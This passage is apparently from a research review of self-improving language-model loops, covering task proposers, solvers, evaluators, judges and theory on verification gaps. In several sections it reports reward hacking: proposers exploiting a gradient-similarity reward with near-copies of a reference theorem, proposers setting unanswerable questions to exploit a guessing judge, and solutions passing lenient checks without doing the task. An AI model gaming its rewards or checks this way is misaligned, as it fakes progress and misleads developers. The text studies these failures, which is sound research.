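The reward peaks at p = 0.5 because the solver learns from comparisons between several attempts at the same question. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the comparison has nothing to teach. As Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) show in *Explorer-Zero*, a solver that succeeds with probability q will have G attempts that all succeed or all fail with probability

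q<sup>G</sup> + (1 − q)<sup>G</sup>

With eight attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time when q is 0.5, about 10% when q is 0.25, and about 66% when q is 0.05.

Huang and colleagues give a related argument, in which the distance between the current solver and the best possible one is at least p(1 − p)/2β², where p is the chance of a correct answer and β is a training constant. This lower limit is largest at p = 0.5, but the solver may have more left to learn than the limit indicates, so a question with a smaller value might still teach more. R-Zero also measures only agreement among the solver's answers, not the chance that an answer is correct.

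All the figures in the paper show improvement, but they disagree on its size. After three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B on seven mathematics benchmarks had risen by 6.49 points, from 42.6 to 49.1, though the main table gives a final score of 49.9. For Qwen3-8B, the gain is 5.5 points in the text and 5.1 in the table. The discrepancy is larger for general reasoning, where the abstract reports a gain of 7.54 points for the 4B model but the table shows a gain of 4.9, from 26.3 to 31.2.

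In a fourth round, the 4B model's mathematics score fell to 46.5, and the pseudo-labels had also become less accurate by then. The loop may be most useful as preparation for training on human labels. When Huang and colleagues trained the models on human-labelled mathematics problems after R-Zero, the 4B and 8B models scored 2.35 and 3.69 points higher than models trained on the labelled problems alone.

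Using two models helped. A version with one set of weights for both roles peaked at 47.3 after one round and then declined. Absolute Zero can probably share weights between the two roles more safely because the executor, rather than the solver, supplies the answers.

### Which tasks the two rewards favour

Suppose the solver attempts a task eight times. In Absolute Zero, the number that matters is how many attempts are correct. In R-Zero, it is how many match the most common answer. Leaving out penalties, the proposer earns:

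| Attempts that count | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | Cannot happen |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero rewards the proposer most for hard tasks that the solver occasionally gets right, while R-Zero rewards it most for questions on which half of the answers agree. If the solver succeeds four times instead of twice, the proposer's reward falls in Absolute Zero and doubles in R-Zero.

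The table might suggest that an Absolute Zero proposer should aim for tasks that are almost impossible. But the solver will usually fail such a task every time, and the proposer then earns nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is q, the proposer's average reward over eight attempts is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)<sup>8</sup>

The second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the average reward is 0.13 for a task with a 2% chance of success and 0.50 for one with a 50% chance. It peaks at 0.65 for a task that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. More attempts would move the peak towards harder tasks, because the solver would be more likely to succeed at least once.

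The difference between correctness and agreement matters more than the difference between one in four and one in two. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, and the solver's eight attempts give 12 four times, 15 twice, and 9 and 20 once each. R-Zero gives the proposer the full reward of 1, adopts 12 as the pseudo-label and trains the solver to repeat the mistake. A loop with Absolute Zero's rule and a trusted answer key would count two successes, give the proposer a reward of 0.75 and reward the solver for answering 15.

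An ambiguous question can also earn the full reward in R-Zero if the model interprets it one way in half of its attempts and in other ways in the rest. Huang and colleagues point out that their filter removes questions with very little agreement among the answers, which are often badly posed. But the filter keeps a badly posed question if half of the answers agree, because it selects questions with that level of agreement.

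A loop with a trusted check on answers can still set itself bad tasks. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that a proposer rewarded only for medium difficulty often turns to badly posed or unsolvable tasks, which look difficult but teach nothing. Its loop rewards the proposer only if the task passes a quality filter, much as Absolute Zero requires a program to run and give a repeatable output.

### How much does training the proposer help?

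These reward rules are worth the trouble only if a trained proposer sets better tasks than an untrained one. Several experiments have tested this by training the solver but giving the proposer no reward of its own:

| Loop and model | Test | Before | Solver rewarded only | Both rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | Coding and mathematics | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero rerun, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
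| Absolute Zero rerun, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |

The rerun comes from *CompassPlay* (2026), which used a different set of benchmarks. Its solver-only figures come from a single run, so the small difference in mathematics means little.

In Absolute Zero, most of the gain came from practice at solving tasks, and rewarding the proposer added at most one or two points. The proposer and solver share weights, so the proposer changes as the solver learns, even when the proposer earns no reward. In R-Zero, where the proposer is a separate model, training the proposer accounted for about two-thirds of the 4B model's gain but only a third of the 8B model's.

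One explanation for the modest effect is that a success rate measures how hard a task is but not whether it teaches anything useful. Two tasks that the solver gets right half the time may exercise quite different skills. *CompassPlay* therefore rewards the proposer for the direction in which a task would move the solver's weights. That direction is the gradient. The method computes one gradient from the proposed task and its verified solution, and another from a set of reference problems that represent the skills the developers want. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

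r = cos(g<sub>task</sub>, g<sub>ref</sub>)

A task's reward is 1 if training on the task would move the weights in the same direction as training on the reference problems, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. A task can receive this reward only if the solver gets it right on some attempts but not all.

With 32 human-written mathematics problems as the reference, this reward produced average scores of 58.4 in coding and 50.4 in mathematics, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 under Absolute Zero's rule. The solver still trained only on coding tasks. Training took 95 GPU-hours instead of 71, and the two methods scored about the same after 60 GPU-hours each. The reward also made the loop more dependent on human data, although 32 problems are far fewer than the thousands in an ordinary training set.

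A proposer can exploit this reward too. In a second experiment, on proving theorems, the proposer could see its reference theorem. By round 75, near-copies of that theorem made up 96% of the proposals eligible for reward, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced their share to below 0.5%.

### Setting tasks for agents that use tools

Unlike a question about a Python program, which contains everything the solver needs, a task for an agent often depends on an environment, such as a shop's database. A proposer that has not looked at the database may write a task about returning an order that does not exist. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), the proposer explores the environment with its tools before it writes anything. It must then produce an instruction, a verification function (code that decides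 whether an attempt succeeded), an example solution and three failure cases.

For example, the instruction might be to exchange a blue mug from a specific order for a green one. The verification function inspects the order afterwards, and the example solution is a list of tool calls that makes the exchange. The failure cases might return the mug for a refund, exchange it for a red one, or change the wrong order. The loop tests all four with the verification function and admits the task only if the example solution passes and every failure case fails.

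The example solution shows that at least one sequence of actions satisfies the check, and the failure cases show that the check is not too lenient. A function that tested only whether the order had changed would accept the example solution but also the refund, so the loop would reject the task.

Most proposed tasks are filtered out. With Llama-3.1-8B as the proposer, 47.7% had a verification function that ran, 9.5% also had an example solution that passed, and 5.2% met every condition. One of the researchers then examined 50 attempts at tasks from each stage of filtering. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, but it increased the share of attempts that passed without doing what the instruction asked, because lenient checks are easy to satisfy. Adding the failure cases eliminated these false passes. Many attempts still failed unfairly, often because the instruction left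 out necessary information, such as which order to return in a request to return "one of my latest orders".

For the main experiment, the same model wrote 800 tasks, made about 12,000 attempts at them and trained on its successes. The researchers then tested it on existing human-made tasks in the same four environments:

| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 31.8% |
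| Web browsing | 16.2% | 44.9% |
| Retail service | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| Airline service | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 23.5% |

The average success rate on a single attempt nearly doubled, as the paper reports, but more than 60% of the gain came from web browsing. The two customer-service environments improved by 4.1 and 1.7 points. An older method, in which the model proposed tasks without exploring and judged its own attempts, reached an average success rate of 12.9%. Because the two methods differ in both exploration and judging, it is unclear from this comparison how much of the benefit came from the checks.

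Adding tasks helped more than making extra attempts at the same ones. In the calculation environment, extra attempts at 200 tasks slightly lowered the score on the test tasks, while extra attempts at 800 tasks steadily raised it. Zhou and colleagues also found that the agent mostly learned skills specific to each environment. They did not train the proposer, so nothing in the loop made the tasks harder as the solver improved.

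*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does train the proposer. Its loop follows R-Zero but gives the solver a Python interpreter for mathematics problems. As in R-Zero, the proposer is rewarded for questions on which the solver is uncertain. It also receives a bonus for each time the solver uses the interpreter, up to four times per answer. The interpreter helps with calculation but does not check the answers. The pseudo-label still comes from a vote among the solver's answers, so training gives less weight to questions on which they disagree.

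Qwen3-8B's mathematics score rose from 49.2 to 58.2, which the paper reports as an 18% improvement relative to the starting score. Access to the interpreter alone raised the untrained model's score to 53.2, so the loop added five points. The score rose in each of the three rounds, to 55.1, 56.5 and then 58.2.

Over the same rounds, the average number of tool calls per task grew from 1.65 to 2.60. This shows that the proposer responded to the bonus, but not that its tasks became more valuable. The first-round solver passed 64% of the first round's tasks and 51% of the third's, which is better evidence that the tasks got harder. However, faulty questions can also lower the pass rate. One third-round question asks for the probability that certain points on a circle are blue but gives no rule for how the points are coloured.

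Training the proposer seemed to matter much more here than in Absolute Zero or R-Zero. Without it, the mathematics score was 46.8, lower than before any training. The paper does not explain why practice on an untrained proposer's questions would make the model worse, when similar practice in R-Zero improved the same base model.

Other loops avoid votes by building the check into the task. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model plants bugs in real software and then, in a separate role, repairs them. Before the model attempts a repair, the loop runs the code to confirm that the bug is present and reproducible. It then uses tests that come with the bug to check whether the repair works. A failed repair can become a new, harder bug.

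Explorer-Zero, by Liu and colleagues, reuses the idea behind Alice and Bob, in which the proposer demonstrates a task by doing it. The proposer explores an environment, chooses a goal and carries it out, while the loop saves the state of the environment at the end and at any useful steps along the way. The solver starts where the proposer started, sees only the written instruction, and succeeds if it makes the same final changes. The task must be possible because the proposer has already reached that final state, although the instruction may describe it badly.

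The saved steps also make failed attempts informative. If a task has three steps and four attempts complete none, one, one and two of them, a simple pass-or-fail reward would give all four attempts 0, leaving the solver nothing to learn from. Explorer-Zero gives them 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67. The proposer's reward peaks at a success rate of one half, as in R-Zero, but Explorer-Zero calculates that rate from verified successes rather than matching answers. The proposer also earns small bonuses for including intermediate steps and using varied actions, and a filter rejects tasks with duplicate steps.

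On AppWorld's simulated phone apps, a 30B model trained this way completed 59.7% of the test tasks, compared with 51.9% when trained on tasks from the Self-Challenging method and 62.7% when trained on human-written tasks. The loop came within three points of the result with human-written tasks. AppWorld's developers report that producing the data for the environment took five months of human effort. People still had to build the simulated apps that the proposer explored.

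## What can serve as the evaluator when there is no answer key?

Running a program is the most reliable check for a loop with no trusted answers. When Absolute Zero's executor runs a function and gets [1, 2, 3], the result does not depend on any model's judgment. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) notes that rewards of this kind take little compute and are relatively hard to exploit.

But running a program shows only what it does, not whether it does the right job. In the shop example, the first cleaning script ran without errors but deleted 29 refunds. Execution also needs a repeatable result, which is why the loop that Pu and colleagues studied broke down when its task pool filled with programs whose output varied. And some tasks, such as writing a resignation letter or a marketing plan, produce no code to run.

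Loops that cannot rely on execution alone can use three main evaluators: tests built from outside facts, agreement among a model's own answers, and a learned judge.

| Evaluator | What it measures | What it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program execution | What the code does | A task with a computable, repeatable result | The code runs but does the wrong job |
| Tests from outside facts | Whether the output fits published values, formats and known properties | Good sources on the subject | The tests are too loose, or no source covers the hard part |
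| Agreement among answers | How consistent the model is | Short answers that a program can compare | The model repeats the same mistake |
| Learned judge | How closely the output fits the judge's learned preferences | A judge that can tell good work from bad at the current level | Training finds cases that the judge scores wrongly |

### Tests built from outside facts

The CoEvoSkills evaluator had to estimate how accurate an orbital period should be, and it set the tolerance far too loose. OpenSkill, the loop by Yan and colleagues, reduces this guesswork by looking facts up.

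The loop runs two searches before it writes any tests. One collects documentation, code and papers for the generator to use in writing the skill. The other collects facts for the evaluator, of four kinds:

- values that a person could work out by hand for a small, well-known input
- fixed properties of a dataset, such as its number of rows or shares that must add up to one
- ways of cross-checking a result with a different tool
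- published examples with known inputs and outputs.

The second search prompt includes part of what the first search found and an instruction not to repeat it, so the tests and the skill draw on different material. The loop also removes the benchmark's name from every query so that the search engine does not lead it to the answers.

A fresh model session then turns the facts into at most 60 exact tests. Like the CoEvoSkills evaluator, it is given the skill's output but not the skill itself. One test might check that a table has the row count known for a public dataset, and another that a file follows the format in a library's documentation.

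When a test fails, a smaller model classifies the cause as faulty code or missing knowledge. If the code is faulty, with a wrong variable or a badly formatted date, for example, the generator uses the test report to repair it. If the generator lacks a fact, such as which method experts use for this kind of data, the loop runs a new search, up to three per task, and adds the result to the report. Without these searches, the generator might keep rewriting its code when the real problem was a missing fact. The loop stops when every test passes or after three repairs, and it keeps the latest version of the skill.

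On SkillsBench, the skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 25.5% to 43.6% and GPT-5.2's from 25.0% to 42.1%. The best of the other automated methods reached 34.7% and 33.3%, and the human-written skills reached 44.5% and 44.8%. Searching did not help on manufacturing tasks, where Opus 4.6 passed none with skills from any automated method but 46.7% with the human-written ones.

The tests themselves were a much weaker guide than these results suggest. Yan and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of the benchmark's hidden tests on 84 tasks:

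| | Passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed OpenSkill's tests | 33 | 25 |
| Failed OpenSkill's tests | 8 | 18 |

The tests' verdicts matched the real outcomes on 61% of the tasks, while a rule that always predicted failure would have been right on 51%. The success rate was 49% across all tasks and only 57% among those that passed the tests. Yan and colleagues conclude that the tests are good enough to "gate skill generation on their own", but these figures suggest that a pass is too weak a reason to release a skill. The tests can still help the generator find faults during revision.

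Many of the wrong verdicts were near misses. Of the 25 skills that OpenSkill's tests wrongly approved, 12 passed about 81% of the hidden tests on average, 11 passed about half, and two passed none. Some of the 11 produced a well-formed file with the wrong numbers. Of the eight skills wrongly rejected, three had failed one or two overly strict tests. For the other five, the testing process itself had broken down, mostly on jobs such as security patches and build repairs, which do not suit tests of this format.

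The paper's most favourable figure is that OpenSkill's tests covered 88.9% of what the hidden tests were meant to check. For 15 randomly chosen tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that 120 of the 135 hidden tests had a counterpart with the same purpose. But two tests with the same purpose can give different results. In the CoEvoSkills astronomy task, the evaluator and the oracle both tested the accuracy of the period, though the evaluator's test was far more lenient. A comparison of purposes would count the oracle's test as covered. The 15 tasks averaged nine hidden tests each, so 88.9% coverage leaves about one test per task without a counterpart, and failing a single test fails the task.

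More rounds of testing did not make up for weak tests. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% without a skill. With a skill from the loop, it scored 82.7% when the loop allowed three rounds, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. Yan and colleagues suspect that the later rounds fitted the skill to the loop's own tests. When the skill was written without searches or tests, the model scored 74.5%. Adding either one alone raised the score to about 81%, still slightly below the result without a skill.

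It is also uncertain whether OpenSkill worked entirely without an oracle. According to the paper, the loop never uses the hidden tests while building a skill, but the paper's appendix mentions one pass-or-fail signal from those tests, which the loop uses when it calls the evaluator again to write deeper tests. That signal would reveal no test content, but CoEvoSkills used the same kind of signal to decide when its tests needed to be harder.

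### Agreement among a model's own answers

R-Zero and Agent0 replaced the answer key with a vote, which needs neither a search nor a program to run. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between a correct pseudo-label and a correct reward to explain why voting can work well at first and then mislead.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 15. In eight attempts, the model answers 12 twice, 15 once, and five other wrong numbers once each. The vote makes 12 the pseudo-label. The five other wrong answers still receive a reward of 0, so five of the eight rewards are correct. Training then makes 12 more common. When the model answers 12 seven times and 15 once, all eight rewards are wrong, because the loop rewards the mistake and gives nothing for the only correct answer. Pan and colleagues call this the "consensus trap".

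In one experiment, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on its own votes. During training, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of correct pseudo-labels stayed near 70%. Discarding questions with little agreement among the answers helped only at first, because training made the answers more uniform whether they were right or wrong. The agreement threshold soon stopped separating good labels from bad ones.

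CoVerRL adds a check on the reasoning behind the vote. One model acts as both generator and verifier, and its questions come from a human-written mathematics set with the answers removed. For each question, the loop does the following:

1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most common answer becomes the provisional pseudo-label.
2. The model switches to the verifier role, reads up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer, and marks each one correct or incorrect.
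3. The loop trains on the question only if more than half of those marks are "correct".
4. The verifier earns a reward for approving solutions with the most common answer and for rejecting one with the least common answer, with equal numbers of checks on each side.
5. After a rejection, the generator tries again and earns a reward if its new answer matches the pseudo-label.

A verifier trained on the majority vote can still catch some of the vote's mistakes, because the vote is right on most questions and the verifier checks how a solution reached its answer rather than how many others agree with it. If the verifier learns to recognise a faulty step on questions where the vote is right, it may spot the same fault behind a popular wrong answer elsewhere. It is unlikely to catch an error that the model makes on every question of a certain kind.

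With the verifier, pseudo-label accuracy in the 1.7B model rose from 75% to 88%, and the share of correct rewards stayed above 90%. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks after the model had checked its first answer and, if it found a fault, revised it:

| Model | Before training | Voting alone | CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.1 | 33.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 29.4 | 35.3 |
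| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 41.1 | 45.8 |

More than half of each gain over voting was already present in the first answers, so the cleaner labels improved the generator as well as the revisions.

The verifier remained far from reliable. During training, the share of wrong solutions it rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of correct ones. The paper also reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in checking its own work on one mathematics benchmark rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. By then, however, 76.8% of its first answers were correct, so approving every answer would have scored nearly 77%.

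Training the verifier was essential. When Pan and colleagues froze it, the 1.7B model scored 64.6% on the same benchmark, compared with 71.9% for the full method and 65.0% for voting alone. The training examples also had to be balanced. In a comparison run that combined voting with an existing method for training self-correction, the verifier came to reject almost everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero.

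### Learned judges

Voting requires answers that a program can match, but two good marketing plans may have hardly a sentence in common. A learned judge can score such work by reading the task and the response.

A model may be a useful judge even when a simple rule could mark the answers. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Using a model as the judge gave better results than using a rule that checked for the exact wording of a reference answer, probably because the model could accept a correct answer in different words. Results improved further when the judge shared the solver's weights, so that it changed as the solver trained.

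Sun and colleagues built a loop called Agentic Self-Learning, in which one model takes three roles. The proposer searches for information and writes a question with a reference answer. The judge checks the pair several times, and the loop discards it if the average mark is too low. The solver then attempts the question repeatedly, and the judge marks each attempt 1 or 0. The proposer's reward is the entropy of those marks, a measure of how mixed they are:

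H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

Here p is the share of attempts marked correct. The reward is 0 if all the marks are the same and reaches its maximum of 1 when half are correct. Like R-Zero's reward, it favours questions of medium difficulty. But marks can be mixed because the solver sometimes succeeds or because the judge is guessing, and the formula gives the same reward in both cases.

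This weakness became serious when the researchers stopped training the judge. In the early rounds, the questions became harder and the solver improved. By the third round, the proposer was writing questions that were far too hard or had no answer. The judge's marks on them were close to random, so the proposer received a high reward, the solver had nothing useful to learn, and the test score levelled off. A developer who checked only whether the solver had learned to write convincing wrong answers could miss this failure, because it came from the questions.

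Training the judge in every round let the solver improve for longer, although progress still slowed eventually. The researchers then gave the judge human-sourced questions in the third round, equal in number to 1% of a rival search agent's training data. Each question came with its true answer, marked correct, and a wrong one written by GPT-4o-mini, marked incorrect. This raised the solver's test score above what the loop had reached with its own data.

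The outside answers may have helped because the judge's usual training was only loosely tied to the truth. The paper says the loop stores the judge's earlier marks and trains the judge against stored marks, but it also describes this training as grounded in rule-based verification. If the reference was only the judge's own past marks, training could make the judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

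J-Zero, by Chu and colleagues, addresses this problem by labelling the judge's training examples according to how each response was made. The loop has a proposer, a solver and a separate judge. The proposer gets a higher reward when the judge gives the solver's responses low scores, with penalties for repetition and bad formatting. The solver's reward is the judge's score. The loop keeps the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most, to avoid wasting practice on hopeless ones.

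The judge learns from pairs of responses to the same task, and the loop makes these pairs in two ways. In one, it treats the solver's response as better than the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other, the proposer splits the task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the answers. The loop treats the combined response as better than one the solver writes in a single attempt. The training loss for a pair is

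L = −log σ(J(x, y<sup>+</sup>) − J(x, y<sup>−</sup>))

where J is the judge's score, x is the task, y<sup>+</sup> is the supposedly better response and y<sup>−</sup> the other. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the judge scores the better response 2 and the other 1, it gives a 73% probability that the label is right, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss 1.31, so training corrects the judge more strongly.

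All of this depends on correct labels. Chu and colleagues checked them by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which response in each pair was better, showing each pair in both orders and leaving out ties. Claude preferred the solver's response to the proposer's in 87.9% of the pairs at first and in about 66% later. The researchers attribute the drop to harder tasks, on which neither response was strong.

In the first round, Claude preferred the combined responses in only 21.1% of the pairs, so nearly four in five labels were wrong. The figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached about 70% to 80%, as the solver got better at answering the parts. Chu and colleagues argue that the two kinds of pair complement each other, because each is reliable when the other is weak. But the judge trained on equal numbers of both, which implies that only about 55% of its labels were right in the first round.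 A loop could avoid many of these wrong labels by adding the combined responses only after the solver had improved.

The scores of Qwen3-4B still rose through all ten rounds:

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with a trained judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen-judge version kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, which fits the paper's argument that a fixed judge limits how far a solver can improve. It still achieved most of the total gain, 7.8 of 9.5 points on checkable tasks and 6.8 of 11.2 on open-ended ones. But another team had already trained that judge on a curated set of preferences, so the "zero data" in the paper's title applies to the tasks and responses, not to the judge's earlier training.

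The judge also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of judges. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hardest pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style. This matters because a judge that prefers polished writing would train the solver to produce it regardless of content. However, other language models graded the open-ended benchmarks, so the gains on those tasks do not show that people would prefer the responses. Llama-3.2-3B also improved much less, gaining 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

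### Work that depends on expert judgement

Judging a research proposal is harder than judging an email or a travel plan, because results may take months and experts often disagree about what matters. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. A model that predicted expert preferences well could do some of the reviewing in a loop that generates research ideas.

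Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, each labeled with the preference of one researcher who reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

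Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. They calculated this figure by drawing a score for each proposal from people who had not discussed it with the labeller, because proposals for different questions often had different reviewers. On the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Before discussion and filtering, researchers had agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance, so the benchmark consists of relatively clear cases.

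Even on these, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels only 60% of the time at its highest computation setting, and 48% when it used little computation. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better than guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is narrow.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, much closer to the human estimate. A loop could therefore get better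 judgements by showing each pair in both orders and leaving out the question, though 18 pairs are too few to establish how much leaving it out would help.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered view. The researchers did have only about six minutes to assess each proposal and four to discuss it. According to the commenter, Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The 60% figure therefore measures quick judgements and may understate what a model could do with more research.

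Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this test of judgement, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. A loop that relied on either model to choose between proposals would be choosing almost at random.

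## When should a loop be expected to gain, and can it exceed what the model already knows?

An evaluator can make many mistakes and still be useful, but how much harm they do depends on the candidates it receives. As an illustration, suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. If a share p of all candidates is good, the share of good ones among those it accepts is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p))

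For 1,000 candidates, this gives:

| Good candidates | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Share of accepted that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 720 | 40 | 95% |
| 500 | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 200 | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| 50 | 45 | 190 | 19% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in every row, but it accepts more errors on hard tasks because the generator makes more errors there. A loop that keeps making its tasks harder therefore moves down the table unless its generator or evaluator improves fast enough to compensate.

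When good candidates are scarce, rejecting bad ones matters most. If 200 of 1,000 candidates are good, an evaluator that accepted every good one would raise the share of good candidates among those accepted only from 53% to 56%. Reducing the proportion of bad candidates it accepts from 20% to 10% would raise that share to 69%.

### When a noisy evaluator is good enough

A skill library keeps every skill the evaluator accepts, so if only 53% of accepted skills are good, nearly half the library would be faulty. The same evaluator's errors can do less harm in reinforcement learning, which compares average rewards. A good answer receives 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.2, however rare good answers are, so training shifts the model towards good answers.

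Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise the evaluator's quality as

J = (share of good answers accepted) − (share of bad answers accepted)

which is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 in the example. In their model of training, bad answers die out whenever J is above zero, and noise only slows this down. At zero, training has no direction, and below zero it makes the model worse. They tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards while training a 3B model to write Python programs. Accuracy on separate validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

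OpenSkill's tests accepted 80% of good skills and 58% of bad ones, so their J is 0.22. That could be enough to guide training.

The analysis follows one question at a time, which helps to explain why voting can mislead a model from the start. In the earlier consensus-trap example, the vote at first rejects the only good answer and accepts two of the seven bad ones, so J is −0.29. Training on that question pushes the model the wrong way even though most of the rewards are correct.

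The theory also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that one kind, making up a fifth of the wrong answers, always passes and the others never do. The evaluator still accepts 20% of wrong answers, and J starts at 0.7. But the kind that always passes gets an average reward of 1.0, compared with 0.9 for a good answer, so training could make it more common.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looked for growth in wrongly rewarded answers using test suites that were naturally weak, not artificially corrupted, and found none. The share of these answers fell in one of three settings and stayed flat in the other two, instead of dying out as the theory predicts. Close to half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that developers could have identified in advance. An acceptable average error rate can therefore hide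 a group of tasks on which the evaluator regularly rewards faulty work.

What counts as an error also depends on the goal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of evaluator noise, points out that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false acceptance if the reward is meant to encourage valid reasoning.

### The generation-verification gap

When a model judges its own work, the loop can gain only if the model judges more reliably than it produces. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity they could measure. If A is average accuracy, f the generator and g the evaluator, the generation-verification gap is

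gap(f, g) = A(f's answers after g has filtered them) − A(f's answers)

In the opening illustration, the gap is 32 points when half of the candidates are good and 33 when a fifth are. The two gaps are nearly equal, but the first is 64% of the largest possible gap and the second only 41%. Song and colleagues call this percentage the relative gap.

To gain, a loop needs a positive gap, answers that vary enough for the evaluator to choose between them, and training that reproduces the quality of the filtered answers. If training loses some of that quality, the loop gains the gap minus the loss.

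Song and colleagues had models score 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models. The smallest models had almost no positive gap on mathematics, even when they could answer some of the questions. With a suitable scoring method, the relative gap grew steadily with the model's training compute. When one model scored another's answers, a stronger evaluator widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a stronger generator's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. This could explain why J-Zero's solver levelled off with a frozen judge.

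Models did not always gain from checking their own answers, even on tasks where checking is easy in principle. Checking a finished sudoku takes far less work than solving one, but only the largest models gained from judging their own solutions to small puzzles. For one 72B model, filtering solutions by these judgments added 17 points to an accuracy of 8.8%. The same model answered 41.5% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering added less than one point. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little on trivia because a model either has the relevant fact or does not.

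Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with more training on the fact, then reopened when the models trained on unrelated material, because they lost the ability to produce the answer faster than the ability to recognise it.

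The two findings are compatible. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested candidates that someone else supplied, while Song and colleagues filtered the model's own answers. A model that can recognise a fact but never produce it has no correct answer to select when it judges only its own.

Recognition can also go out of date. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. In a skill loop, an evaluator with this weakness might approve a script that uses a command the software no longer supports.

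### Sharpening

If a closed loop learns only from its own judgments, its gains need an explanation, since no new information enters. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that the model already contains good answers that it does not reliably produce. They define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the responses it rates most highly:

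π̂(x) ≈ arg max<sub>y</sub> r<sub>self</sub>(y | x)

Here x is the task, y is a possible response, r<sub>self</sub> is the model's own score for that response, and π̂ is the sharpened model. The simplest score is the probability that the original model assigns to the whole response. Finding the most probable response can be very hard, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy. A loop can therefore sample many responses to each task, keep the highest-scoring one, and train the model to produce it directly.

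Huang, Block and colleagues first tried the selection step without training. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat the usual method of picking the most probable next token at each step. Training on the selected responses kept some of the benefit. Their theory requires the original model to give good responses enough probability for sampling to find them, although deliberate exploration can relax this requirement.

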